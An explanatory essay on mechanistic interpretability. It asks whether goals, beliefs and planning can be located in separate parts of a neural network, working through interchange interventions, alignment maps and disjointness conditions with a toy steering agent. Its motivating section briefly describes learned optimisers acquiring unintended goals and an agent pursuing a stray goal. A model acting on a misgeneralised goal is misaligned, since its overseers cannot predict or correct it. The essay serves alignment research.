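# Requiring goals, beliefs and planning to occupy separate parts of a neural network

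## Goals, beliefs and planning as variables inside a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often billions, that a training procedure has adjusted rather than a person writing them by hand. Reading the numbers one by one explains very little. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what such a network computes. Some of its practitioners hope to show that a network has a goal, beliefs about its surroundings, and a planner that uses both to choose actions. To show this, they need a mapping from the goal, the beliefs and the plan to the parts of the network's internal state that represent them.

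Researchers with enough freedom to choose how they map goals and planning onto a network can find a goal and a planner in almost any network. One proposed safeguard is to require the goal, the beliefs and the plan to occupy separate parts of the network. To judge that safeguard, we need to define some terms and use a toy agent small enough to work through by hand.

### Activations, layers and directions

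A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit holds a number called its activation, and the network computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before, starting with the input and finishing with the output. The activations of a layer with 500 units form a vector of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space, which moves when the input changes.

A single unit sometimes carries recognisable information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit's activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Information can also lie along a direction, a weighted combination of units. For example, in a layer with two units, the sum of their activations may track something that neither tracks alone. A few directions together span a subspace.

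Researchers disagree about how networks usually store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses: that individual units are the natural carriers, that linear subspaces are, or that information may sit in arrangements that only a non-linear function can pick out. The hypothesis a researcher accepts will largely determine which mappings they find reasonable.

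### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2, so the circuit computes whether the two pairs show the same relation (both matching or both differing). Psychologists have given this task to toddlers and chimpanzees.

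An intervention overrides one of the rules and sets a variable directly. If we set B2 to 1, for example, C equals B1 whatever the values of A3 and A4. We can work out this result from a causal model, but not from a table of inputs and outputs alone. This is why a causal model can describe how a system arrives at its output as well as what the output is.

Setting part of a network to an arbitrary number may push a layer into a state that no input would produce, so researchers often copy the value from another run of the same network instead. This is called an interchange intervention. The network runs on a base input, and the replacement value comes from its run on a source input. Suppose the circuit's base input is 0, 0, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. If the second pair of the source input matches, its B2 is 1, and copying that value into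 the base run changes C to 1. To try the same thing on a network, researchers run it on the source, record the values of the units thought to hold B2, and then run it on the base with those values copied in. If the network works like the circuit and those units do hold B2, its output changes too.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define it formally in *Causal Abstraction* and illustrate it with a network whose weights they chose by hand to do the pairs task on three shapes. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to swap one of the two intermediate variables and 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. The network gives the predicted output after every swap, so its IIA is 100 per cent.

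### Alignment maps

Hand-built networks are obliging. In a trained one the right variables may be present without lining up with the units, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, have an example of this that one can check on a calculator. Their network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden units:

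- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. That happens only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes AND. An obvious causal model has variables V1 and V2, which copy x1 and x2 respectively, and an output V1 AND V2. The obvious mapping assigns h1 to V1 and h2 to V2.

Now suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we swap V1. In the causal model, V1 becomes 1 and V2 is already 1, so the output is "true". In the network, h1 takes its source value of 0.60 and h2 keeps its base value of 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". The mapping is therefore wrong, but it fails on only this one of the sixteen possible pairings of a base with a source for V1, so its IIA for that variable is still 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

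Swapping h1 went wrong because the hidden layer holds the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back gives new coordinates, y1 and y2, that exactly equal x1 and x2. If we swap y1 instead and then rotate forward again so the network can continue, all sixteen swaps succeed.

The rotation here is an alignment map, Sutter and colleagues' term for an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher then assigns each variable in the causal model a group of these coordinates, called its block. The function must be invertible so that the researcher can convert altered coordinates back into activations for the rest of the network to use. A rotation is a simple example, but the definition so far also allows far more complicated invertible functions.

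### An agent in three parts

The essay *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* takes as a working hypothesis that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The agent updates the world model as observations come in. The planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict where they lead, and the representation of values determines which outcome the agent prefers. The causal model relevant to goals is a simple version of this, in which a planner uses a goal and a belief to produce a plan, and the plan determines the action.

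This is close to how psychologists tell goals from habits. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour as goals combining flexibly with new knowledge about the world. If experimenters move the water in a maze, a rat that soon stops running to the old spot has passed a standard test for having a goal, while one that keeps going there has a habit. In the three-part model, the first rat's belief has changed, its goal has stayed the same, and its planner has combined the two again.

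The model also explains why finding a concept inside a network is not enough to tell a belief from a goal. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system which believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, although both represent the same thing. They differ in the role the representation plays in producing action, and interventions are the natural way to test for that.

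### Why people look for the parts

The usual reason for looking for a goal inside a network is that its behaviour during training can leave the goal undetermined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave an influential early statement of this worry. It calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. On this view, whether a trained network is an optimiser and what objective it has are both facts about its internal structure. The paper imagines an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, but in a maze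 with blue doors and some red objects, the two goals would lead the agent to different places. Someone who could read the agent's goal beforehand could predict where it would go.

A real agent's behaviour can also fit either a goal or a belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to steer through small grids to a goal square. One variant included a key but no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Either a stray goal (keys are worth having) or a false belief (this key opens something) would account for this. The two explanations call for different corrections and would predict different behaviour in other grids.

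If researchers can read a network's goal, they might also be able to replace it. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding the network's internal search process and its internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, then connecting the two. If this worked, engineers would set the network's objective directly, so any gap between the objective used in training and the one the network acquired would no longer matter. Choosing a good objective would still be as hard as before.

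The proposal needs a search process that can accept a new goal, and several commenters on the essay doubted that trained networks have one. One gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines a general search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. If it were told to maximise its number of pawns instead, those heuristics would stop helping and its table of solved endgames would be worthless. In a separate thread, another commenter raised a similar worry about A*, a standard search algorithm that uses heuristics to run faster. Wentworth replied that such heuristics tend to depend on the environment and not on the goal, as straight-line distance does in a maze. Neither side settled the question with evidence from a trained network, but the disagreement shows that a goal can be replaced only if the rest of the system does not have the old goal built into it.

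### The steering example

The smallest agent with a goal, a belief and a planner is a driver with two choices. Its goal g is to go left (0) or right (1), and its belief b is that its steering is normal (0) or reversed (1). Its planner computes p = g XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of g and b is 1, and the driver acts on p.

| Goal g | Belief b | Plan p | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left) | 0 (normal) | 0 | turn the wheel left |
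| 0 (left) | 1 (reversed) | 1 | turn the wheel right |
| 1 (right) | 0 (normal) | 1 | turn the wheel right |
| 1 (right) | 1 (reversed) | 0 | turn the wheel left |

Suppose an instruction in the agent's input sets g, and the result of a test turn sets b. These origins matter because g and b play the same role in the formula. The belief can also be false. An agent that wants to go left and wrongly believes its steering works normally will turn the wheel left and travel right.

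Someone who sees only which way an agent turns the wheel cannot recover its goal. A left turn fits both an agent that wants to go left and trusts its steering and one that wants to go right and thinks the steering is reversed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that even a full account of how an agent behaves does not split uniquely into a planning algorithm and a reward function, and that preferring simple splits does not solve the problem. So one has to look inside the agent or add assumptions that don't come from its behavior.

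An interchange intervention on g copies its value from a source run into a base run. Suppose the base agent wants to go left and believes its steering is reversed (g = 0, b = 1), so it turns the wheel right (p = 1). The source agent wants to go right and believes its steering is normal (g = 1, b = 0), so it also turns the wheel right (p = 1). Copying g from the source into the base gives g = 1 and b = 1, so p = 0 and the agent turns the wheel left, which neither agent did in its original run. If the swap had copied the plan instead of the goal, p would have stayed at 1.

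To test a network trained to behave this way, a researcher would choose a block for g, record its value on the source input, write that value into the base run and check whether the output changes to a left turn. There are four combinations of g and b, so there are sixteen pairings of a base with a source. A block with no influence on the output would give the predicted action in the eight pairings where base and source share a goal. A block that held p instead of g would also give it in eight, the ones where base and source share a belief. An IIA of 50 per cent is therefore no evidence for a mapping, and a researcher who claims to have found g should get close to 100 per cent.

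Even 100 per cent may not settle the matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) took one small network trained to compute XOR, the same function as the planner above, and searched for every account of which logic gates it uses and where they are. They found 45,702, most of them incompatible with one another. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, there is an alignment map that fits the algorithm to the network.

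Researchers disagree about what follows from this kind of result. Li and colleagues, writing about world models, allow only mappings from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, because a very complicated mapping reveals little about the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm under any invertible re-description, but they say that some of these statements explain little. They think a good explanation should help predict what the system will do on untried inputs, which a mapping foreign to the network's own workings is unlikely to do. On either view, someone who wants to know where the driver will go tomorrow, or to give it a different destination, faces much the same practical question of what conditions a mapping must meet to show that a network has a goal, a belief and a planner.

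## Why an unrestricted mapping can find any algorithm in a network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, then for any algorithm that performs a network's task, some map matches the network to that algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent. The theorem covers only interchange interventions, including those whose source run already contains a swap.

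### The five assumptions

The theorem assumes that:

1. one could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended;
2. no layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations;
3. every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some activations in that layer would lead the remaining layers to give that output, with no tie for first place;
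4. the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them, with one unit for each and at least one left over in every layer;
5. the network solves the task, giving the right output on every input.

Text and digital images satisfy the assumption that inputs can be listed, because a text is a finite string from a finite vocabulary and an image is a finite grid of pixels, each with finitely many possible values.

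The assumption that no layer loses information looks more doubtful, but Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random. This holds even though many network components can turn different values into the same one, as when a common type of unit outputs zero for every negative input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the result still holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two prompts that gave the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text of a prompt from a layer's activations. Their guarantee can fail if engineers round a model's numbers coarsely to save memory.

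Reachability can also fail, because a language model with a large vocabulary may have a few words it can never rank first, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The last two assumptions limit what "any algorithm" means. A procedure with a hundred steps that must happen in sequence will not fit into a network with forty layers. The network and the algorithm must also both solve the task, so they already agree when nobody intervenes, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network that can't do what the algorithm does.

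### The proof, worked through on the steering agent

Suppose a network performs the steering task, but nobody knows how. The proof still gives a recipe for finding a goal g, a belief b and a plan p inside it.

In a layer with three units, the recipe first reserves one new coordinate for g and one for b, leaving the third spare. The plan depends on both g and b, so it gets a coordinate in a later layer.

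The task has four possible inputs, so the layer has four ordinary states, which all differ because the layer loses no information. To define the new coordinates, we number these states from 1 to 4 and set all three coordinates of each state to its number.

| Run | Goal g | Belief b | New coordinates (g's, b's, spare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (left) | 0 (normal) | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0 (left) | 1 (reversed) | 2, 2, 2 |
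| 3 | 1 (right) | 0 (normal) | 3, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 1 (right) | 1 (reversed) | 4, 4, 4 |

One can now read each variable from its own coordinate. In g's coordinate, 1 or 2 means left and 3 or 4 means right. In b's coordinate, an odd number means normal and an even number means reversed. A language model has infinitely many possible inputs instead of four, but one can list them, and there are enough real numbers to give each input on the list a different number.

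Now we can try a swap, with run 2 (wants left, steering reversed) as the base and run 3 (wants right, steering normal) as the source. Copying g's coordinate from the source into the base gives 3, 2, 2. No ordinary run has this combination, so we are still free to choose which activations it stands for. According to the table, g is now 1 and b is 1, so the algorithm predicts p = 0, a left turn. Some activations in this layer lead the remaining layers to output a left turn, and small enough changes to those activations leave the output the same, so there are infinitely many to choose from. We pick one that no ordinary run uses and let 3, 2, 2 stand for it, and the network turns left, as predicted.

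The other mixed combinations get the same treatment. Three coordinates with four values each make 64 combinations. Four belong to ordinary runs, and each of the other 60 gets an unused set of activations chosen for the output it produces. Pairing off the remaining activations and coordinates makes the function invertible. The later layer that holds p then goes through the same procedure, with 64 states to number instead of four. The spare coordinate is included for such later layers because it records the base input even when a swap overwrites both g and b.

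In this match, the planning happens in the map. Whoever builds the map has to work out g XOR b for each of the 60 mixed combinations and choose activations that produce the result. The network contributes only four distinct states and some way of reaching each output. By contrast, in a network that keeps g in one unit and b in another, the same swap produces g = 1 and b = 1. The network reaches that state without intervention when the instruction is "right" and the steering is reversed, and its own later layers compute the XOR.

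Rejecting any map whose swaps create activations the network never produces, as that contrast suggests, would also rule out respectable interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that swaps commonly leave a network in unnatural states. Adding a term to the map's training objective reduced this divergence in a language model based on Llama without hurting accuracy, but that only lowers the risk that a swap works through a hidden pathway and doesn't eliminate it.

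### Separate blocks are free after free recoding

In the steering example, g and b never share a coordinate, and the same holds for the variables of every algorithm the theorem covers. Sutter and colleagues define a match so that each variable must have its own separate block of the new coordinates, and their proof gives each variable a single coordinate. So requiring variables to occupy separate coordinates rules out none of these algorithms if a researcher can first recode the activations with any function.

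The blocks are separate, but their contents overlap because every coordinate in the table identifies the whole run. For example, the number 3 in g's coordinate occurs only in run 3, so it determines the agent's belief as well as its goal.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that programs are far too easy to find in physical systems if the notion of running a program is loose enough. Chalmers replied in the 1990s that one should split the program's state into components and require the physical system to have a part for each, which is close to requiring disjointness. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, regard the new theorem as an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind. The steering example shows why Chalmers's requirement does not block this argument: the researcher can meet it by inventing a part for each component.

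Researchers therefore have to restrict the choice of coordinates before looking for the variables, and disjointness has to hold in those coordinates. The strictest choice is the network's own units, which gives the condition known as constructive abstraction. A looser choice allows rotations. A rotation of a 16-unit layer has 120 adjustable angles, which is a lot of freedom, but far less than choosing an output separately for every mixed state. Researchers also can't recode freely after fixing the blocks. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved that the only recodings guaranteed to preserve every match built on a given set of blocks are those that work inside each block and then, at most, shuffle the coordinates.

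### Finding the maps in practice

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found using distributed alignment search, which trains the map. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, runs many swaps, and adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. The researcher then measures the IIA on new swaps.

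Their main experiment used the hierarchical equality task. This is the task of the two-pair circuit, except that each item is now a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, which got over 99 per cent of answers right, and looked for three algorithms:

- "both equality relations" works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results;
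- "left equality relation" works out the left pair's result separately and does the rest in one step;
- "identity of first argument" copies the first item into a variable and does everything else in one step.

The experiments also used three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units unchanged, so the search only chooses which units to assign to each variable. The orthogonal map can rotate or reflect the layer's activations. The non-linear map was a reversible neural network with ten layers in the main comparison, which made it much deeper than the network under study. Each search used 1.28 million swaps for training and 10,000 new ones for testing.

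The identity map generally did worst. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the two algorithms that compare pairs fell substantially in the third layer. With the non-linear map, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the fall with orthogonal maps is not evidence that the network works out the pair results early on and has merged them by the end.

The search also worked on untrained networks. With random weights and the most complex map, IIA for "both equality relations" exceeded 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The theorem does not apply here, because an untrained network does not solve the task. But every test swap sends the layer's activations through the map and back, so a powerful map can do the comparison itself and produce activations that the later layers will turn into the right answer.

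"Identity of first argument" was the exception. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspected that the network had discarded the first item, so they checked 1.28 million inputs with each of ten random seeds. No two inputs produced the same activations, so the information was still there. When they trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99 per cent on those examples, but with the full training set it never got above 55 per cent, even on the examples it had trained on. They concluded that the map was too small for the function the proof requires. Geiger and colleagues stress that such maps are hard to find, and they are right in this case, although ten layers were enough for the other two algorithms.

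I would put the most weight on a less prominent experiment in which the experimenters knew the right answer beforehand.

Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs, where the answer is "true" if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third both match. One algorithm computes these two conditions separately and joins them with OR. A second algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and requires both. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained a network to hold the first algorithm's variables in chosen units of its second layer. In that layer, identity and orthogonal maps gave a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the first algorithm and about 75 per cent for the second, while the non-linear map gave almost the same IIA for both. When they trained the network to hold the second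 algorithm's variables instead, the identity and orthogonal maps gave 100 per cent for the second algorithm and about 65 per cent for the first, and the non-linear map gave 100 per cent for both.

### Language models that cannot do the task

Further experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and then Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The map could use half the coordinates of a middle layer for this variable, and it was trained on a million swaps.

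Only the two larger of the four model sizes (160 million and 410 million parameters) learned the task. The non-linear map nevertheless reached a perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters failed at the task, but the map still aligned the algorithm with them, though less accurately than before their training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training left the activations of these small models bunched together and harder for the map to use.

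In five further training runs of the largest model, most versions gave a perfect alignment, but none of the maps the researchers tried worked for one version that had learned the task. They attributed this to poor training of the map.

### Where the unrestricted maps failed

The test sentences in these experiments were new, but they reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the non-linear map no longer worked on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. So the map for the random network had depended on the particular names, while the map for the trained network had picked up something that carried over to others. This result covers only one model and one layer, but it is the clearest sign in the paper that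 a test on unfamiliar inputs can separate a network that does a task from one that does not. It does not show that such a test can distinguish between two algorithms for a task the network has mastered.

The IIA of linear maps also tracked the model's ability during training. The 410-million-parameter model begins to master the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave a near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training began. The linear map's IIA rose roughly with the model's accuracy and approached 100 per cent only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but admit they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been performing a little of the task itself.

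Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. No rotation separates the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model. Allowing any map avoids missing such variables but will find ones that the network doesn't store. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma.

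### What follows for goals, beliefs and plans

In these experiments, the networks compare lists of numbers and fill in names. These tasks don't involve an agent, and nobody looked for a goal. The result extends to agents because a goal, a belief and a planner form a causal model, and the theorem applies to it as to any other.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour left open the possibility of telling an agent's goal from its planner by looking inside it. With an unrestricted map, looking inside cannot separate them, because every division into goal and planner that reproduces the behaviour also has a perfect match in the activations. The language model that kept picking up useless keys is an example. If a causal model with a stray goal and one with a false belief both predict its moves correctly, both can reach an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network.

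The match would still give a kind of control, since setting g's coordinate to a value that means "right" makes the steering network act as though it wanted to go right. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees this for every what-if question that can be expressed in the causal model. But the control comes from the 60 entries in the map, and none of them covers a new fault, such as the car pulling to one side. People wanted to find the goal to predict or redirect the agent in situations like that.

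Restricting the coordinates first changes the result, as the steering agent shows. An algorithm with no goal or belief in it can also compute the agent's plan. It sets q to 1 if the instruction and the test result are both 1, sets r to 1 if at least one of them is, and turns right if r is 1 and q is 0. This always gives the same action as g XOR b. Suppose a network keeps the instruction in one unit and the test result in another, and no recoding is allowed. Assigning g to the first unit and b to the second gives the predicted action in all sixteen swaps of g. Assigning q to either unit and r to the other gives it in only nine of the sixteen swaps of q. With an unrestricted mapping and a spare unit, both algorithms would have predicted the action in all sixteen swaps.

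## What disjointness requires

Disjointness requires that no unit, coordinate or direction belong to more than one variable. How strict this requirement is depends on which coordinates a researcher may use. The strictest version allows only the network's own units. A looser one allows directions in a layer's activations, and an even looser one allows a limited kind of non-linear recoding.

### Separate units

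Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, defined the strictest version, which they call constructive abstraction. For a neural network, it has three parts:

1. Each variable in the causal model gets its own set of units, and no unit belongs to two sets. Units that no variable needs go into a leftover set.
2. For each variable, a function computes its value from the units in its own set and no others.
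3. Interventions agree at both levels. If we set all the units in a variable's set, the network then behaves as the causal model does when that variable takes the corresponding value. We can produce every combination of the variables' values in this way.

The hand-built network for the pairs task meets all three conditions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues assign the first four units of its first hidden layer to the first pair's result and the other four to the second pair's. Each half of the layer receives input from only one pair, because the weights from the other pair are all zero. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover set.

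This version does not allow recoding across sets, but it allows any function within a set. For example, a goal could be "right" whenever an odd number of its units are active. This version assumes that a network stores each variable in units that it uses for no other variable.

Variables that overlap cannot always be set independently, as an example from Beckers and Halpern shows. In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels, so nobody can set the first count to 5,000 and the second to zero. If a goal and a belief overlapped like this, some questions of the form "what would this agent do if it believed the same things but wanted something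 else?" would have no answer.

A description with overlapping variables can still be good. Beckers and Halpern also describe a moving object first by its velocity, height and mass, and then by its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so the three quantities can't be divided between them. Beckers and Halpern accept the second description as a weaker kind of abstraction of the first, one that allows only interventions that set all three quantities together.

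### Separate directions

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, subject to a few technical conditions, any match that allows every intervention on the high-level variables is constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, offer counterexamples of a kind familiar from neural networks. In the simplest, two concepts lie along perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, tilted relative to the axes, which correspond to individual units. One can still set each concept independently of the other, but only by changing both units.

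This case satisfies the second version of disjointness. Under that version, a researcher can recode a layer with any invertible linear function, such as a rotation or a stretch, and then give each variable its own group of the new coordinates, so that each has its own subspace. This assumes that every variable moves the activations along its own fixed directions and that the contributions of different variables sum.

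The directions do not have to be perpendicular. Suppose a layer with two units stores the driver's goal g along u = (1, 0) and its belief b along v = (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees from u. The activations are then g × u + b × v. The goal can be read by taking the dot product of the activations with r = (1, −0.577), which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Because r is perpendicular to v, the belief has no effect on the result, which equals g up to rounding. The dot product with u would instead give g + 0.5b, a mixture of the goal and the belief.

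| Goal g | Belief b | Activations | Dot product with u | Dot product with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5 | 1 |

The vector (0, 1.155) recovers the belief in the same way. So the two variables are disjoint even though their directions are 60 degrees apart. In two dimensions, disjointness requires only that the directions not lie along the same line.

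Because of the angle, swapping values as if the directions were perpendicular can give the wrong state. Take a base run with g = 0 and b = 1, at (0.5, 0.866), and a source run with g = 1 and b = 0, at (1, 0). Copying the component along u gives (1, 0.866). This state has a goal of 0.5, measured by the dot product with r, which is halfway between left and right, because the swap also carried over part of the difference in belief. Copying the component along r sets the goal to 1 but lowers the belief from 1 to 0.5. The correct method is to measure the change in the goal with r and add that change along u, which gives (1.5, 0.866), the state for g = 1 and b = 1.

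With three variables in two dimensions, no procedure works. Suppose the layer also stores a third variable along w = (−0.5, 0.866). Then u + w = v, so setting only the goal and the third variable to 1 gives the same activations as setting only the belief to 1. Englberger and Dhami use such a case to model superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The three directions are different, but the variables no longer have separate subspaces that someone could set independently.

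### A goal recoded from a plan and a belief

Suppose instead that one unit in the steering network holds the plan p and another holds the belief b, and that the later layers turn the wheel right whenever the first unit exceeds 0.5. No unit holds the goal g. But p = g XOR b implies g = p XOR b, so anyone who can see both units can compute the goal. A researcher could recode the layer from (p, b) to (p XOR b, b) and report that the first new coordinate is g.

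The recoding is invertible, g and b each have a coordinate, and every swap produces the predicted action. But to set g to 0 in the real units while leaving b alone, we have to make the first unit equal to 0 XOR b, which is b. Setting the goal to left therefore means copying the belief into the plan's unit, and setting it to right means writing the opposite of the belief there. Setting a variable should mean giving its units a fixed value, but here the value depends on what another unit holds.

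Geiger and colleagues identify two properties that make an operation behave like setting a variable. The order in which we set two different variables should not matter, and setting the same variable twice should replace the first value with the second. Suppose b is 0 and we set the goal to "left" by copying b into the first unit. If we then write 1 into the second unit, the units hold (0, 1), which represents the goal "right" under the recoding. If we do these steps in the opposite order, the units hold (1, 1), which represents "left".

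The researcher can repair this by changing what it means to set b, so that every change of belief also rewrites the plan's unit. Both properties then hold, so checking them alone does not reveal that the mapping is false. Requiring separate units does reveal it, because working out g takes both units and leaves none for b. If we assign one unit to g and the other to b anyway, only eight of the sixteen swaps of each variable give the predicted action, whichever unit we assign to g.

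Linear recoding does not fix the mapping either. In a base run where both units hold 0, the steering is normal, so the car should go in the direction of the source's goal. After a linear swap of g, the first unit holds a weighted sum of the source's p and b. The source's goal is "right" when exactly one of these is 1, so each weight must exceed 0.5. But then the sum also exceeds 0.5 when both are 1, so the car turns right even though the source's goal was "left". At least one swap must therefore fail. The recoding (p + b, b) gets twelve of the sixteen swaps of g right, which might look like partial success to someone who did not know how the network worked.

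So the first two versions of disjointness rule out this false mapping, which is allowed only if the researcher can define the coordinates with a function such as XOR.

### A limited non-linear recoding

Banning all non-linear recodings would exclude some reasonable ones. For example, polar coordinates, which describe a point by its distance and direction from the origin, would separate a symbol from its position in the small recurrent networks that repeat sequences. They also leave the researcher nothing to adjust, so the researcher can't build the answer into the recoding.

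The third version of disjointness therefore allows non-linear recodings from a family chosen beforehand, and then requires separate blocks. Its assumptions about encoding depend on the family. Using polar coordinates, for example, assumes that length and direction carry different variables.

Additive maps are a broader family that pass each block through its own non-linear function and add the results to get the activations. A variable's contribution may then follow a curve instead of a straight line, but it still cannot depend on what the other blocks hold. This greatly limits the recipe for finding a goal in any steering network, which relies on choosing activations separately for 60 mixed combinations. In an additive map, each of the four values of each of the three coordinates contributes one fixed vector, so twelve vectors determine the activations for all 64 combinations, and they must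 add up to the right activations for the four ordinary runs. An additive map could still fit a false story by luck, particularly in a large layer, but the researcher can no longer choose the result of each swap individually.

### Which recodings preserve the blocks

Two researchers may agree that a network has separate blocks for g and b but use different coordinates to describe them. Some differences are harmless, such as measuring the goal on a different scale. But if a network stores (g, b) and someone recodes it as (g XOR b, b), the goal no longer has its own block. Zaghw and colleagues use this XOR recoding, with unnamed binary variables, to introduce their theorem about which recodings are safe.

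The theorem covers a fixed division of coordinates into blocks and every constructive abstraction that assigns one variable to each block. An invertible recoding preserves all of these abstractions if and only if it applies an invertible function to each block separately and then optionally reorders the coordinates. The researcher must keep track of which block each coordinate came from.

The function inside a block can be arbitrarily non-linear. The coordinates of different blocks can also be interleaved, because a block is a set of coordinates that need not be adjacent.

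One direction of the proof is simple. If a recoding has this form, we can find a variable by collecting its coordinates from their new positions, undoing the function and reading the block as before. The other direction uses the most demanding causal model, whose variables are the complete contents of the blocks. If a recoding preserves this match, we can recover everything in each old block from the corresponding new block alone. Because the whole recoding is invertible, two different states of the new block can't lead back to the same old contents. So the contents of each new block are an invertible function of the contents of the old one.

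A recoding that mixes blocks must break at least one abstraction, but it can leave a particular one intact. Suppose a network has four binary units, x1 to x4. The goal is x1 XOR x2, so it is 1 when the first two units differ, and the belief is x3 XOR x4. Now add x3 to both of the goal's units using XOR:

(x1, x2, x3, x4) → (x1 XOR x3, x2 XOR x3, x3, x4)

The recoding puts information from the belief's block into the goal's block. Both of the goal's units flip if x3 is 1, and neither does if it is 0. The two units differ after the recoding exactly when they differed before, so the goal can still be read from them alone. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and both the goal and the belief are still 1. Writing (1, 0) into the goal's block before the recoding corresponds to writing (1, 0) after it if x3 is 0, or (0, 1) if x3 is 1, and both stand for a goal of 1.

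This example shows why checking whether a block contains information about other variables is not enough to judge a mapping. The goal's first unit now carries some information about the belief's block, but the rule for reading the goal cancels it out.

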